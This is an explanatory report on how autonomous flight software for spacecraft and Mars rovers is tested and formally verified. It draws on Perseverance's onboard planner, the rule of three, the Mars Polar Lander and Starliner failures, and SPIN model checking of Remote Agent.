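# Safety assurance and verification for autonomous software in spacecraft and planetary robots

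## Why spacecraft act on their own, and what assurance means

Spacecraft and planetary rovers depend on software to run their engines, heaters, antennas and instruments. Most of that software carries out instructions that people wrote on the ground, but some can choose actions in flight without waiting for a human command, an ability engineers call autonomy. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), describes an autonomous system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no outside control.

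Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe, preferably before launch, that the software will stay within the authority it has been given. Mistakes in space are hard to undo because technicians can almost never reach the machine, and for much of a mission controllers cannot send a correction in time.

### Why the ground cannot decide everything

Radio commands travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Space Academy gives the one-way times as 1.3 seconds to the Moon, 3 to 21 minutes to Mars and 33 to 53 minutes to Jupiter, depending on the planets' positions. For Mars, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated a maximum of about 22 minutes in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, while NASA quotes 4 to 24 minutes for its Perseverance rover. A command and its reply take at least twice as long. A person on Earth can still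 steer a vehicle on the Moon by camera, as Soviet drivers did with the Lunokhod rovers in the 1970s. A driver steering a Mars rover this way would see each rock many minutes late, and a command to stop would take just as long to arrive.

Some spacecraft manoeuvres end before anyone on Earth can know they have begun. When NASA's Juno probe reached Jupiter in July 2016, it had to fire its main engine for 35 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick Into Planned Autopilot for July 4* put the one-way signal time at nearly 48 minutes, so news that the burn had started would reach Earth about 13 minutes after the burn was due to end. Controllers had sent the command that started the arrival sequence days earlier, and during the burn they could only listen. A Mars landing presents the same problem on a smaller scale. The descent lasts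 about seven minutes, and a signal takes longer than that to make the round trip except when Mars is near its closest to Earth. Controllers have limited ability to intervene even in a long manoeuvre. Europa Clipper, a NASA probe due at Jupiter in April 2030, will burn its engines for about six hours, according to JPL's *Europa Clipper Press Kit*. A correction could arrive during the burn, but it would be based on data more than an hour old by then.

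Contact also stops for days or weeks about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and charged particles near the Sun distort radio signals. McBrayer and colleagues assumed that communication fails when Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, which gave an average outage of 11.8 days for the eight alignments between 2034 and 2049. At 3 degrees, the limit below which controllers of the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stopped communicating, the average rises to 19.6 days. Lost data can be sent again, but a partly received command is dangerous, as JPL's *Mars in a Minute* explains, so controllers send simple task lists in advance and then stop transmitting. For the 2023 alignment, the European Space Agency loaded three or four weeks of commands onto its two Mars orbiters instead of the usual one, SciTechDaily reported.

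For satellites in Earth orbit, the limit is often the number of people available to operate them. LizzieSat-1, a 100-kilogram commercial satellite about 510 kilometres up, sends data to ground stations at least 16 times a day, according to *ASTRA* (Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025), which describes a NASA autonomy experiment on board. A small team can handle that, but a thousand such satellites would make at least 16,000 passes a day, roughly one every five seconds. SpaceX's Starlink constellation already has several thousand satellites. No plausible staff could read the telemetry from every pass and write replies, so software has to make most of the routine decisions. Some of that software can run on the ground, so large constellations need automation but not always autonomy on the satellite itself.

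### From a plan on the ground to a turning wheel

Planners on the ground normally choose a spacecraft's activities and check them against its limits. A control centre then transmits the resulting commands. The flight software, which runs on board, checks each command and either stores it or passes it to the right subsystem, whose electronics drive actuators such as motors, valves, thrusters and heaters. ECSS (2025), the European Cooperation for Space Standardization's current standard on operating uncrewed spacecraft, requires commands with the wrong length or a bad checksum to be stopped on arrival. This first check catches damaged commands, but it cannot catch a well-formed command that is a bad idea.

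Autonomous software can make decisions at different levels of this chain. AIAA describes three broad layers. The top layer selects goals and orders activities, the middle layer turns them into paths, and the bottom layer runs feedback loops that keep the vehicle on its path. Most engineers would call the bottom layer automated rather than autonomous because it has so little to decide. Autonomous software also doesn't have to control the actuators directly. In the LizzieSat-1 experiment, NASA's software runs on a separate processor and communicates through the satellite's own flight computer. The first version of the software could only monitor. When the planned second version predicts a low battery, it would work out which loads to cut and command the flight computer to switch them off.

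Perseverance's ground team and onboard software share the work of planning the rover's day. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes the onboard planner, which adjusts the timing of the day's activities. For each activity, the ground team predicts its energy use, duration and data volume, with some margin. The team also specifies which activities depend on others and whether each is mandatory or optional, then sends all this to the rover in a plan file.

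A Mars rover has to warm its motors before it can drive. On the older Curiosity rover, ground controllers set the drive's start time in advance and allowed generous time for warm-up, so the rover often sat idle once its motors were warm enough. Perseverance's planner reads the motor temperature and can start the drive as soon as the motors are ready. If the drive ends early, the planner also moves the mandatory science observations earlier. It then checks whether enough energy and time remain for an optional observation, and if not, the rover can go to sleep. People choose the destination, the observations and the limits, and the planner decides when activities happen and whether the optional ones fit. Scientists who need an observation at a particular hour can also restrict how far the planner can move it. At lower levels of control, separate navigation software can choose a path around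 rocks, and motor controllers translate that path into wheel movements.

### The four European levels

ECSS grades this division of labour on a scale from E1 to E4.

| Level | How the mission runs | Typical onboard function |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls normal operations in real time | Stored commands for safety matters only |
| E2 | The ground plans operations ahead; the spacecraft executes them | A scheduler that releases stored commands |
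| E3 | The spacecraft adapts its operations to events | Event-triggered actions and onboard procedures |
| E4 | The spacecraft works towards goals | Replanning of the mission on board |

The levels describe functions better than they describe whole spacecraft. Juno's arrival burn was mostly an E2 operation, a stored sequence that ran on time, but it had an E3 safeguard that let the software restart the engine if the burn stopped early. Perseverance's planner arguably sits between E3 and E4 because it reschedules the day by itself, but only with activities that people have supplied.

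ECSS lets each mission choose its level of autonomy based on practical quantities, such as how long an outage it can accept and how much ground station coverage it will have, so a higher level is not inherently better. The designers must also state how long the spacecraft can continue normal work without any contact. For deep-space missions this is typically ten days plus the longest interruption by the Sun. They must also set a minimum reaction time, in hours, and design the spacecraft so that the ground never has to respond faster. This turns the delays into requirements that engineers can test. At every level, ECSS also requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually.

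### Four kinds of software

The E-levels don't specify how the software makes its choice, which matters at least as much as the level to anyone who has to show that the choice will be safe.

The simplest method is a fixed rule to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. Juno's engine restart followed such a rule. Lakdawalla (2016), in *Timeline of Juno Jupiter Orbit Insertion events*, reported from a NASA briefing that the engine had to fire for at least 20 minutes for the probe to reach orbit, and that the probe had only one chance. Engineers can list the conditions and examine the response to each, although rules that are harmless individually may interact badly. The rules also cover only the situations that somebody foresaw.

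Search-based planners use a model of the possible actions and their effects to search for a combination that reaches a goal without breaking a constraint. Remote Agent, which NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, is the classic example. Such a program can usually produce far too many plans for anyone to inspect, so the evidence has to be about the model, the constraints and the search procedure. Any error in the model can appear in every plan built on it.

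A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or by trial and error. In 2025 a team from the University of Würzburg used one to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, in orbit. AIAA notes that although training may involve chance, the finished network is likely to give the same response to the same input every time, so it is mostly wrong to object that such components are random. However, a slightly different input can produce a drastically different response, so repeating a test reveals little about how the network will respond to similar inputs. Engineers may also be unable to trace a written requirement to any particular part of the network.

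General-purpose language models are also learned components, but their developers train them on very broad material rather than for a single task. In December 2025, JPL used one that handles images as well as text to propose routes for two Perseverance drives. The model ran on Earth. A component's operating domain is the range of conditions for which it was designed and tested. Specifying that domain in writing is hard for a network that only turns a satellite, and much harder for a model that accepts almost any text or image.

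Software is autonomous if it acts without human approval, whichever of these methods it uses. A program that recommends a route to a person is a decision aid, in AIAA's terms, even if it contains the largest neural network available, while a ten-line rule that fires an engine on its own is autonomous.

### Faults, hazards and evidence

Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements. Validation shows that a system meeting those requirements does what the mission needs. Suppose a requirement lets a rover drive only once its motors reach a certain temperature. Engineers verify the software by showing that the wheels stay still below that temperature. They validate the requirement by showing that motors at that temperature can turn safely on Mars. The software could pass verification and still ruin the rover if the required temperature is wrong.

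A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a rover about to drive with its motors too cold. As the wrong temperature shows, a hazard can arise although every program works as specified. Where something does go wrong inside the system, engineers who study dependability separate three stages:

- A fault is the underlying cause, for example a wrong constant in the software that estimates motor temperature. It can lie dormant for years.
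- An error is an incorrect internal state that results when the fault becomes active, such as a stored temperature that is 20 degrees too high.
- A failure occurs when the system stops delivering its proper service: the rover starts to drive, a cold motor jams and the vehicle does not move.

The chain can continue upwards, since the jammed motor is a failure of the wheel but a fault for the whole rover. It can also stop at any step. Reviewers may find the constant before launch, or a second sensor may reveal the false temperature before the wheels turn. Functions that detect and contain such problems in flight are called fault protection, or FDIR (failure detection, isolation and recovery) in European documents.

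An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the rover, the main claim might be that it will not damage its motors by driving them cold. Supporting claims would cover the temperature threshold, the sensors and the software, each backed by test results or analyses. The argument applies only to the stated use, so a case made for one landing site may not hold at a colder one.

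The strength of evidence needed depends partly on risk, which engineers usually express as a combination of likelihood and severity. AIAA argues that severity carries over well to autonomous systems but that likelihood often does not. A manufacturer can measure how long a valve lasts on average, but software does not wear out, and its failures depend on the situations it meets. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for exploration missions, because most of them use a unique craft in a little-known environment and so provide few past cases to count. A precise failure probability for a new autonomous planner therefore deserves some suspicion.

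### Who bears the loss

Three kinds of loss call for different standards of proof. The strictest standard applies where software could injure or kill people, either on board or on the ground beneath a launch or re-entry. Bystanders have not agreed to the risk, and astronauts cannot inspect the code. Crewed missions also have fewer fallbacks. A robotic spacecraft in trouble can often shut down most of its functions and wait for contact, but AIAA notes that waiting in the hope of contact is not viable in crewed operations. A crew on Mars also cannot stand down for the weeks when the Sun blocks the signal, as the robots there do.

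Damage to other spacecraft comes next. A satellite that manoeuvres into another operator's satellite harms someone who had no say in its design, and the debris can threaten more satellites for years. A safety case that satisfies only the owner is therefore too weak, because others are also at risk. The same manoeuvring software may need much stronger evidence in a crowded orbit than in an empty one, and stronger evidence still near a crewed station.

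If a failure harms only the mission, the loss falls mainly on those who paid for it, and they can decide to accept more risk in return for more science. Even so, AIAA observes that uncrewed deep-space missions share many of the assurance needs of safety-critical systems because they are long, expensive and hard to replace, though their worst hazard may be the loss of data. A space agency might reasonably let an experimental planner reschedule a rover's afternoon activities but not let it control the landing.

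Planetary contamination does not fit neatly into any of these categories. NASA plans to end Europa Clipper's mission by crashing it into Ganymede, another moon of Jupiter, so that it does not carry microbes from Earth to Europa, where they could compromise later science. A navigation failure near the end could therefore do lasting harm even after the mission had met all its goals.

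## Testing before flight and its limits

Engineers get most of their evidence about autonomous flight software by running it on the ground and comparing what it does with what it should do. For example, developers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have described how they tested the onboard planner for NASA's Perseverance rover, how many tests they ran and which faults the tests missed. The rover had been on Mars for more than two years when the planner took over, so the developers could test with real plans, and operators could return to the older method if the planner malfunctioned. A team preparing a landing or the first flight of a new capsule has neither advantage.

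### What the planner schedules

Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that until October 2023, the ground team fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. An onboard planner now sets those times. Perseverance uses more power while awake than it generates, so it naps during the day, and the planner decides when it sleeps and wakes. The planner also schedules the heating of motors and instruments. Warming takes longer in the cold of the morning, and two activities that use the same part can share one warm-up. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, calls heating by far the most complicated part of the software.

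To schedule an activity, the planner takes the range of start times the ground team allows and removes any that would break a limit. It finds these by projecting the battery charge, total power draw and other resources over the rest of the schedule. Suppose an observation may start between 10:00 and 15:00. If starting before 11:00 would exceed the rover's power limit and starting after 14:00 would drain its battery too far, the planner can choose any start time from 11:00 to 14:00.

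A separate program runs about once a second and carries out the schedule. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay one if a motor is still cold. The planner builds a new schedule after larger changes, such as when an activity fails or ends much earlier than expected. It also builds one whenever the rover wakes, and about once an hour after that.

### Why it never backtracks

The planner places activities one at a time and, within a scheduling run, never moves one to make room for another, so it can miss a valid schedule. For example, two observations might each need the robotic arm for an hour, one at any time between 10:00 and 14:00 and the other only from 10:00 to 11:00. If the planner places the flexible observation first, at 10:00, it will find no slot for the other one. A planner that backtracked would revisit that choice and try 11:00 instead.

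JPL accepted this weakness because the rover's computer is slow. Its radiation-resistant processor executes about 133 million instructions per second and runs some 90 tasks, many of them more urgent than planning. With backtracking, each added activity can multiply the number of combinations the planner has to try. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give the planner's time limits as an expected 30 seconds per schedule and 60 seconds at most. According to Gaines, the planner averaged six seconds in its first year on Mars. A missed slot usually means a lost observation, but a planner that used the processor for too long could delay software that keeps the rover healthy.

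The simple method also made the planner easier to test. The developers could show that the planner always finishes, because every part of its calculation has a bounded number of steps. To get that guarantee, they replaced a numerical search for heating times with a table. They also built a model that predicted how long each scheduling run would take, which would have let the rover reclaim a little more idle time. They left the model out of the flight version because the gain did not justify verifying the extra software.

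### From light simulation to a full rover

JPL tested the planner in four venues. Moving down the table, real components replace simulated ones.

| Venue | Real components | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner | Writing and trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation Test Set | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Formal tests that depend on the real computer and electronics |
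| Vehicle System Testbed | A complete rover on Earth | Driving, imaging and other activities from start to finish |

The Workstation Test Set can run eight times faster than real time, skip idle periods and process several tests at once. The complete rover can't do any of this, and only one exists, so the team reserved it for checking that everything works together.

Even a complete rover on Earth does not go through the temperature cycle of a Martian day, so engineers tested the heating logic by overwriting temperature readings to imitate that cycle and the warming of a part. Such a test shows whether the planner responds correctly to a given temperature curve, but only data from Mars can show whether a motor there follows that curve.

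### Functions, scenarios and the missing Monte Carlo campaign

One earlier onboard planner ran the Earth Observing One satellite for more than 12 years. Its developers had tested it mainly with scenarios: a typical period of operation, then the same period with altered values and disturbances. Reich and Chien judged this insufficient for Perseverance, because Martian conditions vary more than those in orbit and a rover's activities are less predictable. A scenario tests only the functions needed on the day it covers.

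The team therefore relied mostly on functional tests, each aimed at one capability, such as waking the rover or handling an activity that depends on one that failed. In these tests, a tester can deliberately create a difficult case, such as heating that continues after the main computer goes to sleep, so that another unit has to take over. Scenario tests then checked the functions together, using plans that the team converted from those the rover had already carried out over about 500 Martian days under the older method.

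The team had also intended to run a formal Monte Carlo campaign, in which a computer simulates random combinations of conditions and counts the failures. It dropped the campaign because by then it had real plans and measurements. However, Reich and Chien say such tests would have been critical if the planner had been needed at landing.

Testing with real plans was reasonable because they preserve combinations of conditions that a random generator might miss, but they cover only what one rover encountered in one area. The plans also used fixed start times with generous margins, which the planner changes. In an example from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), a drive scheduled under the older method had a fixed start time with spare time before it, so an overrunning camera activity did no harm. The planner removes some of that spare time, so the same overrun could push the drive past its latest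 permitted start. Ground planners now have to watch for such cases and set a cut-off for the earlier activity. Tests using plans from before October 2023 could reveal little about this problem.

### A phased release, and what got through

The formal test campaign began in October 2021 and covered 182 test cases, which produced 59 problem reports. JPL rehearsed operations on the complete rover in July and November 2022, then tried the planner on Mars three times between May and July 2023, using only its basic capabilities. After a final rehearsal on Earth that August, routine use began on 5 October 2023. By then, more than 150 staff had taken a course on working with the planner.

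The team also divided the planner's capabilities into two releases. The first focused on saving energy during the day, mainly by letting the rover finish early and sleep. The second gave the planner more freedom to reorder activities, and engineers developed and tested it while the first was in use. Operators gained experience with small timing changes before they had to understand a day with reordered activities.

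*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes ground tools that use the same core algorithm as the rover's planner to predict how it may handle a plan. These tools help people spot plans that will produce an unwanted schedule. But they are a poor independent check on the algorithm itself, because an error in the shared code would also appear in the prediction.

According to Gaines, five anomalies in the first year involved flaws in the planner's software, and two of them caused the rover to lose an activity. Reich and Chien counted six anomalies by early 2025, compared with the 59 problems reported in testing. None forced operators to return to the older method. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, an update of the 2025 talk, Chien (2026) reports that the planner had produced more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days by December 2025.

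The planner's benefit appears to be real but moderate. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), citing a paper on the planner, reports that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. An informal analysis in Chien's 2025 talk suggests a gain of similar size. Over more than 300 Martian days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities the team had planned outright. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done under fixed times, because the team can't run the same Martian day both ways.

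### Why nobody can test every case

The planner made about 16 scheduling runs per Martian day on average. If each run had only two possible outcomes, a single day could unfold in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. At eight times real time, one Martian day takes about three hours to simulate, so a single workstation would need roughly 23 years to cover them all. A hundred workstations could finish in three months. The busiest day, however, had 55 scheduling runs, which gives about 36 quadrillion possible histories, too many for any practical number of workstations to simulate. These figures cover only one plan, and they understate the problem because an activity can end at any of hundreds of moments.

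Many of these histories are equivalent. Whether a photograph ends two or three minutes early may make no difference to the schedule, so functional testing relies on grouping similar conditions and trying a few from each group. But the grouping reflects what the testers already understand about the software, and a flaw can lie in a distinction they thought unimportant. The planner lost two activities, one of them because operators activated a plan in an unusual way, over the rover's UHF radio link, and exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file. This could happen even if the plan contained only ordinary activities.

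### The rule of three

If engineers cannot test everything, they can test a random sample and draw a statistical conclusion. Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p*, set this equal to 0.05, the point at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty coincidence:

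(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If software completes *n* test runs without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of *n* runs would end without a failure. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the same claim needs about 47,000 runs. Fixing the fault also weakens the evidence from the earlier runs, because they tested a different program.

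The planner's 182 test cases would support only a weak claim on this basis. If they had been random samples and none had failed, they would limit the failure rate to about 1.6%, or one run in 61. Its record on Mars is stronger, with 384 plans executed by 25 September 2025 and no anomaly that made operators abandon the planner. If those plans were independent and typical of future ones, the chance of such an anomaly would be below about 0.8% per plan. That may well be low enough for scheduling a rover's activities, but it would be alarmingly high for a crewed vehicle.

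### When the numbers become impossible

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed that testing soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Airliner designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand computers running in parallel.

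Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate from the growing time between failures, but the extrapolation has to cover a huge range, and checking it also takes an impractical amount of testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and choose the output by vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together far more rarely. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming independence at such low rates would require the same enormous tests. Knight and Leveson had already found evidence against independence in 1986, when they ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Different programmers tend to make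 mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

The argument concerns measuring reliability and does not show that life-critical software must be unreliable. A simple program with a proof of its main properties may deserve great confidence, but that confidence has to come partly from the design and the proof, because no feasible number of successful runs can supply it. Where people can tolerate a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, a good test campaign can provide most of the evidence. Even then, space missions are at a disadvantage, because a planetary mission usually has one vehicle, while a maker of driverless cars can collect experience from a whole fleet.

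### When the tests differ from the flight

The rule of three assumes that test conditions resemble those in flight. Suppose 1% of Martian days involve a kind of dust storm that the simulator cannot produce, and the software fails in every one. It could pass 30,000 simulated days without a fault, which under the rule would suggest a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and still fail on one day in a hundred on Mars. More fault-free runs of the same simulator would lower the calculated limit without revealing the storm failures.

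Runs also have to be independent. If the software responds identically to identical inputs, repeating one test 30,000 times provides no more information than running it once. Thirty thousand small variations on ten plans are better, but they may all miss the same fault because they share the same structure. Any mistake in the simulator also affects all of them.

Engineers can check a simulator against reality, at least in part. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, did so for a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The network had to aim a sensor in a set direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight that added attitude-control hardware. These later tests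 ran the simulation in a closed loop, so each decision changed the satellite's simulated position, which determined the network's next input. Closed-loop tests can show how one poor decision leads to another, which replaying recorded data would not.

The processor tests revealed a mistake in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Thousands of simpler simulations had not led the team to either problem. The small number of hardware tests is acceptable because their purpose was to find integration faults. They would provide little statistical evidence of reliability, since even eight perfect results are compatible with a failure rate of about 31%.

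After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues reran the ground simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions. Simulated and actual attitude usually agreed to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulator represented that satellite's motion well, but weaker evidence that it could predict a flight, since the team could not have known the exact starting conditions beforehand. They had also not yet added faulty sensors or actuators to the hardware tests.

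Rover drivers rely on simulators in a similar way. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Verma (2026) recounts that they ran thousands of simulations before allowing Perseverance to tilt by as much as 24 degrees. The team also gave the rover new tables of expected wheel slip. Forty-five kilometres of driving gives such models a firm basis, though a steep slope of unfamiliar material could still behave differently.

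For some advanced systems, engineers do not agree on what a simulation should measure, so even a very accurate simulator is of limited help. For the software that works out a spacecraft's position and steers it, engineers usually require the control loop to remain stable if its response becomes somewhat stronger or more delayed than expected. The GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), written by specialists from NASA, ESA and French and German institutions, warns that these traditional margins do not hold for systems that adapt during operation, and that no standard measures have replaced them.

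### Two flights that skipped a complete rehearsal

Mars Polar Lander was lost on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so nobody can prove what happened. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), JPL's Special Review Board concluded that the software had probably shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect contact with the surface. The jolt of the legs unfolding at about 1,500 metres could also trigger them, and the software stored this false signal. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals, found the one already in memory and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended speed.

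Engineers had known that the legs could produce false signals, but the software's written requirements did not describe them. A test with the whole lander could still have revealed the fault. The team ran a leg-deployment test, but incorrect wiring kept the false signal from reaching the software. After correcting the wiring, the engineers repeated the touchdown part of the test but did not deploy the legs again. Each part worked when they tested it, but the fault appeared only when touchdown detection followed leg deployment, as in a real landing.

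Twenty years later, Boeing's Starliner capsule launched without a crew on its first orbital test. The capsule took its mission time from the Atlas V rocket at the wrong moment, which left its clock about 11 hours off. After separation, the software behaved as if the flight were in a different phase. The capsule missed the burn that should have put it into orbit and used propellant on unnecessary thruster firings. Controllers commanded it into a stable orbit, but it could no longer visit the International Space Station.

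While the capsule was still in orbit, engineers checked the rest of the software and found a second serious error. After the service module separated for re-entry, wrong thruster commands could have driven it back into the crew capsule. Boeing sent up a correction before landing.

Boeing had tested the mission in segments. John Mulholland, the programme manager, told reporters in February 2020 that a joint test with the rocket's software had stopped at separation, and that a longer run would have exposed the missed burn. For the service module, engineers had used a software emulator of the propulsion controller, which did not reproduce the real unit correctly. Of the joint investigation's 80 recommendations, which NASA summarised in July 2020, 21 concerned testing and simulation. One was to do a complete test run of the mission before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible.

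Both Starliner errors were in the normal mission sequence, so one faithful rehearsal from launch to landing would have been more useful than thousands of random runs of either half of the mission. The same is probably true of Mars Polar Lander, although its false signal would not necessarily have occurred on every deployment. Statistical testing can show how often unusual conditions cause trouble, but engineers should first make sure that the normal mission works from beginning to end.

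### Letting the software fly before it is in charge

No ground test reproduces everything, so developers eventually need evidence from flight. Hobbs and colleagues call the resulting difficulty a "trust gap". Operators will not trust autonomous software until it has been tested extensively, but they will not allow many tests until they trust it. Staged flight tests reduce the risk by starting with decisions where mistakes are tolerable. Pointing a satellite is a common first step. A bad decision can turn the solar panels or antenna the wrong way, but operators can usually recover from this more easily than from a bad manoeuvre near another spacecraft.

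Shadow mode carries even less risk, because the new software runs on board and receives live sensor data but the spacecraft does not execute its decisions. The existing system or ground operators remain in control, and engineers compare the two sets of choices afterwards. NASA's software on the LizzieSat-1 satellite began similarly, with a version that could monitor the satellite but not command it. Live operation exposes the software to real noise, missing data and competition for the processor, all of which may be less severe in a simulator.

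Shadow mode cannot show what the software's decisions would have led to. For example, if Perseverance's planner ran in shadow mode while the rover followed a fixed schedule, the planner might choose to start a drive at 11:30 while the rover waited until noon. From then on, the rover's battery charge, temperatures and position would depend on the fixed schedule. The planner's next decision would respond to a situation that its own choices would not have created, so a fault that builds up over several decisions may never appear. Someone also has to examine each disagreement between the planner and the schedule to determine which was right.

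To see how the software handles the consequences of its own decisions, a team has to give it real control for a while. In the three trials on Mars in 2023, Perseverance's planner had this control while basic functions and the older method remained available. Some functions, such as landing, can't be introduced this gradually. Landing software can process data during another vehicle's descent without controlling it, but the first time it controls its own lander, the team can't stop halfway and return to the previous method.

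## Formal proof and model checking

Testing covers only a sample of the ways a program can run, while formal methods use logic to draw conclusions about all of them, or at least about every run of a simplified description of the program. The main methods differ in what they need to start with and how much human work they take.

| Method | What it takes in | What it can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
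| Static analysis | Source code | Where certain common errors are, or that there are none | Sorting real errors from false alarms |
| Model checking | A model with a limited number of states, and a property | That no run of the model breaks the property, or an example of one that does | Building a model small enough to search |
| Theorem proving | A description in logic, and a property | That the property follows from the description, even with unlimited states | Skilled labour |

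A static analyser examines code without running it. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, describe its use on control software for Gateway, a space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon. The tools look for breaches of coding rules and for common mistakes, such as reading a variable before it has been given a value. Engineers can repeat the analysis with little effort after every change. But the analyser has no information about the mission, so it cannot detect that a rover's minimum driving temperature is wrong. A tool designed to miss no errors of a given kind will also flag some harmless code, so someone has to check the warnings.

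A model checker automatically searches every state that a model can reach. A state consists of each task's position in its program and the current value of every variable. If the search finds a violation, the tool lists the steps that led to it, so engineers can replay the failure. Holzmann's *Using SPIN* describes SPIN, a widely used model checker for programs in which several tasks run at once.

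Theorem proving derives a property of a system from a logical description of it. People usually have to guide the proof, while software such as Isabelle/HOL checks each step. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof of this kind about a security-related part of PikeOS, a commercial operating system that some spacecraft use. A small component that many missions share is a sensible target because the work benefits more than one mission. For simpler statements about a program, tools such as Dafny can do most of the proof automatically.

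### "Always" and "eventually"

Model checkers and theorem provers both need an exact statement of the property being verified. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for time, such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually".

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, a rover must never be at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high:

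□ ¬(at_B ∧ radiation_high)

A liveness property requires that something good does happen in the end. For example, whenever a condition on the spacecraft breaks, such as a camera turning off unexpectedly, the tasks that depend on it must eventually be informed:

□ (condition_broken → ◇ tasks_informed)

A test can catch a safety violation when it happens, but no test of limited length can refute a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen. If tasks are waiting for a message and have received none after an hour, it might still come a minute later. A model checker can refute the property by finding a dead end, or a loop that the system can repeat forever without sending the message.

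"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a warning that arrives after a year would satisfy the formula. The Gateway engineers therefore used a variant, mission-time linear temporal logic, that attaches a time limit to each such operator, so that a test can catch a violation too.

### What SPIN found in Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent, the planning software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during a short experiment in 1999, allows an unusually direct comparison of model checking, testing and flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how their group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed the software twice.

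One part of Remote Agent made plans, another diagnosed failures, and a third, the executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on first locked that condition in a table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background task, the daemon, compared this table with a record of the spacecraft's actual state. It normally stayed idle until a change to the table or the record signaled it to run. If the camera turned off anyway, the daemon had to stop the tasks that relied on it.

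In April and May 1997, the group modelled this part of the executive for SPIN and checked two properties. The first was that every task releases its locks before it ends. The second, the liveness property above, was that every task relying on a broken condition stops. The group found five errors. In one, the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was releasing a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. Three others could leave tasks running after a condition had broken. The fifth only made some code run twice. One of the errors exposed a major design flaw, and Remote Agent's programmers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the errors.

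Each search took between half a second and 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks because the group had to reduce roughly 3,000 lines of LISP code to 500 lines in SPIN's language by hand.

### A signal that arrives too early

One of the errors could cause the daemon to miss a signal. The same error could occur on a rover where a drive task waits for a heater task to signal that the motors are warm. Each signal adds one to a counter. The drive task compares the counter with the value it last saw and, if they match, sleeps until the next signal.

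The counter is there to catch signals that arrive while the drive task is busy, but it leaves a small gap. The drive task's two steps, checking and going to sleep, can combine with the heater's signal in three ways:

| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal, check | The counter has changed, so the task carries on without sleeping |
| Check, sleep, signal | The signal wakes the task |
| Check, signal, sleep | The task misses the signal and goes on sleeping |

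In the last case, the drive task has already decided to sleep when the signal arrives and does not check the counter again. If the heater task then waits for a reply before sending anything else, both tasks wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

The gap between checking and sleeping may last only ten microseconds. If the signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment within a particular minute, it will fall into the gap about once in six million runs, and testers would need about 18 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A model checker tries all three orders, however unlikely they are. The fix is to put both the check and the start of sleep in a critical section, which is code that other tasks cannot interrupt, so that the third order becomes impossible.

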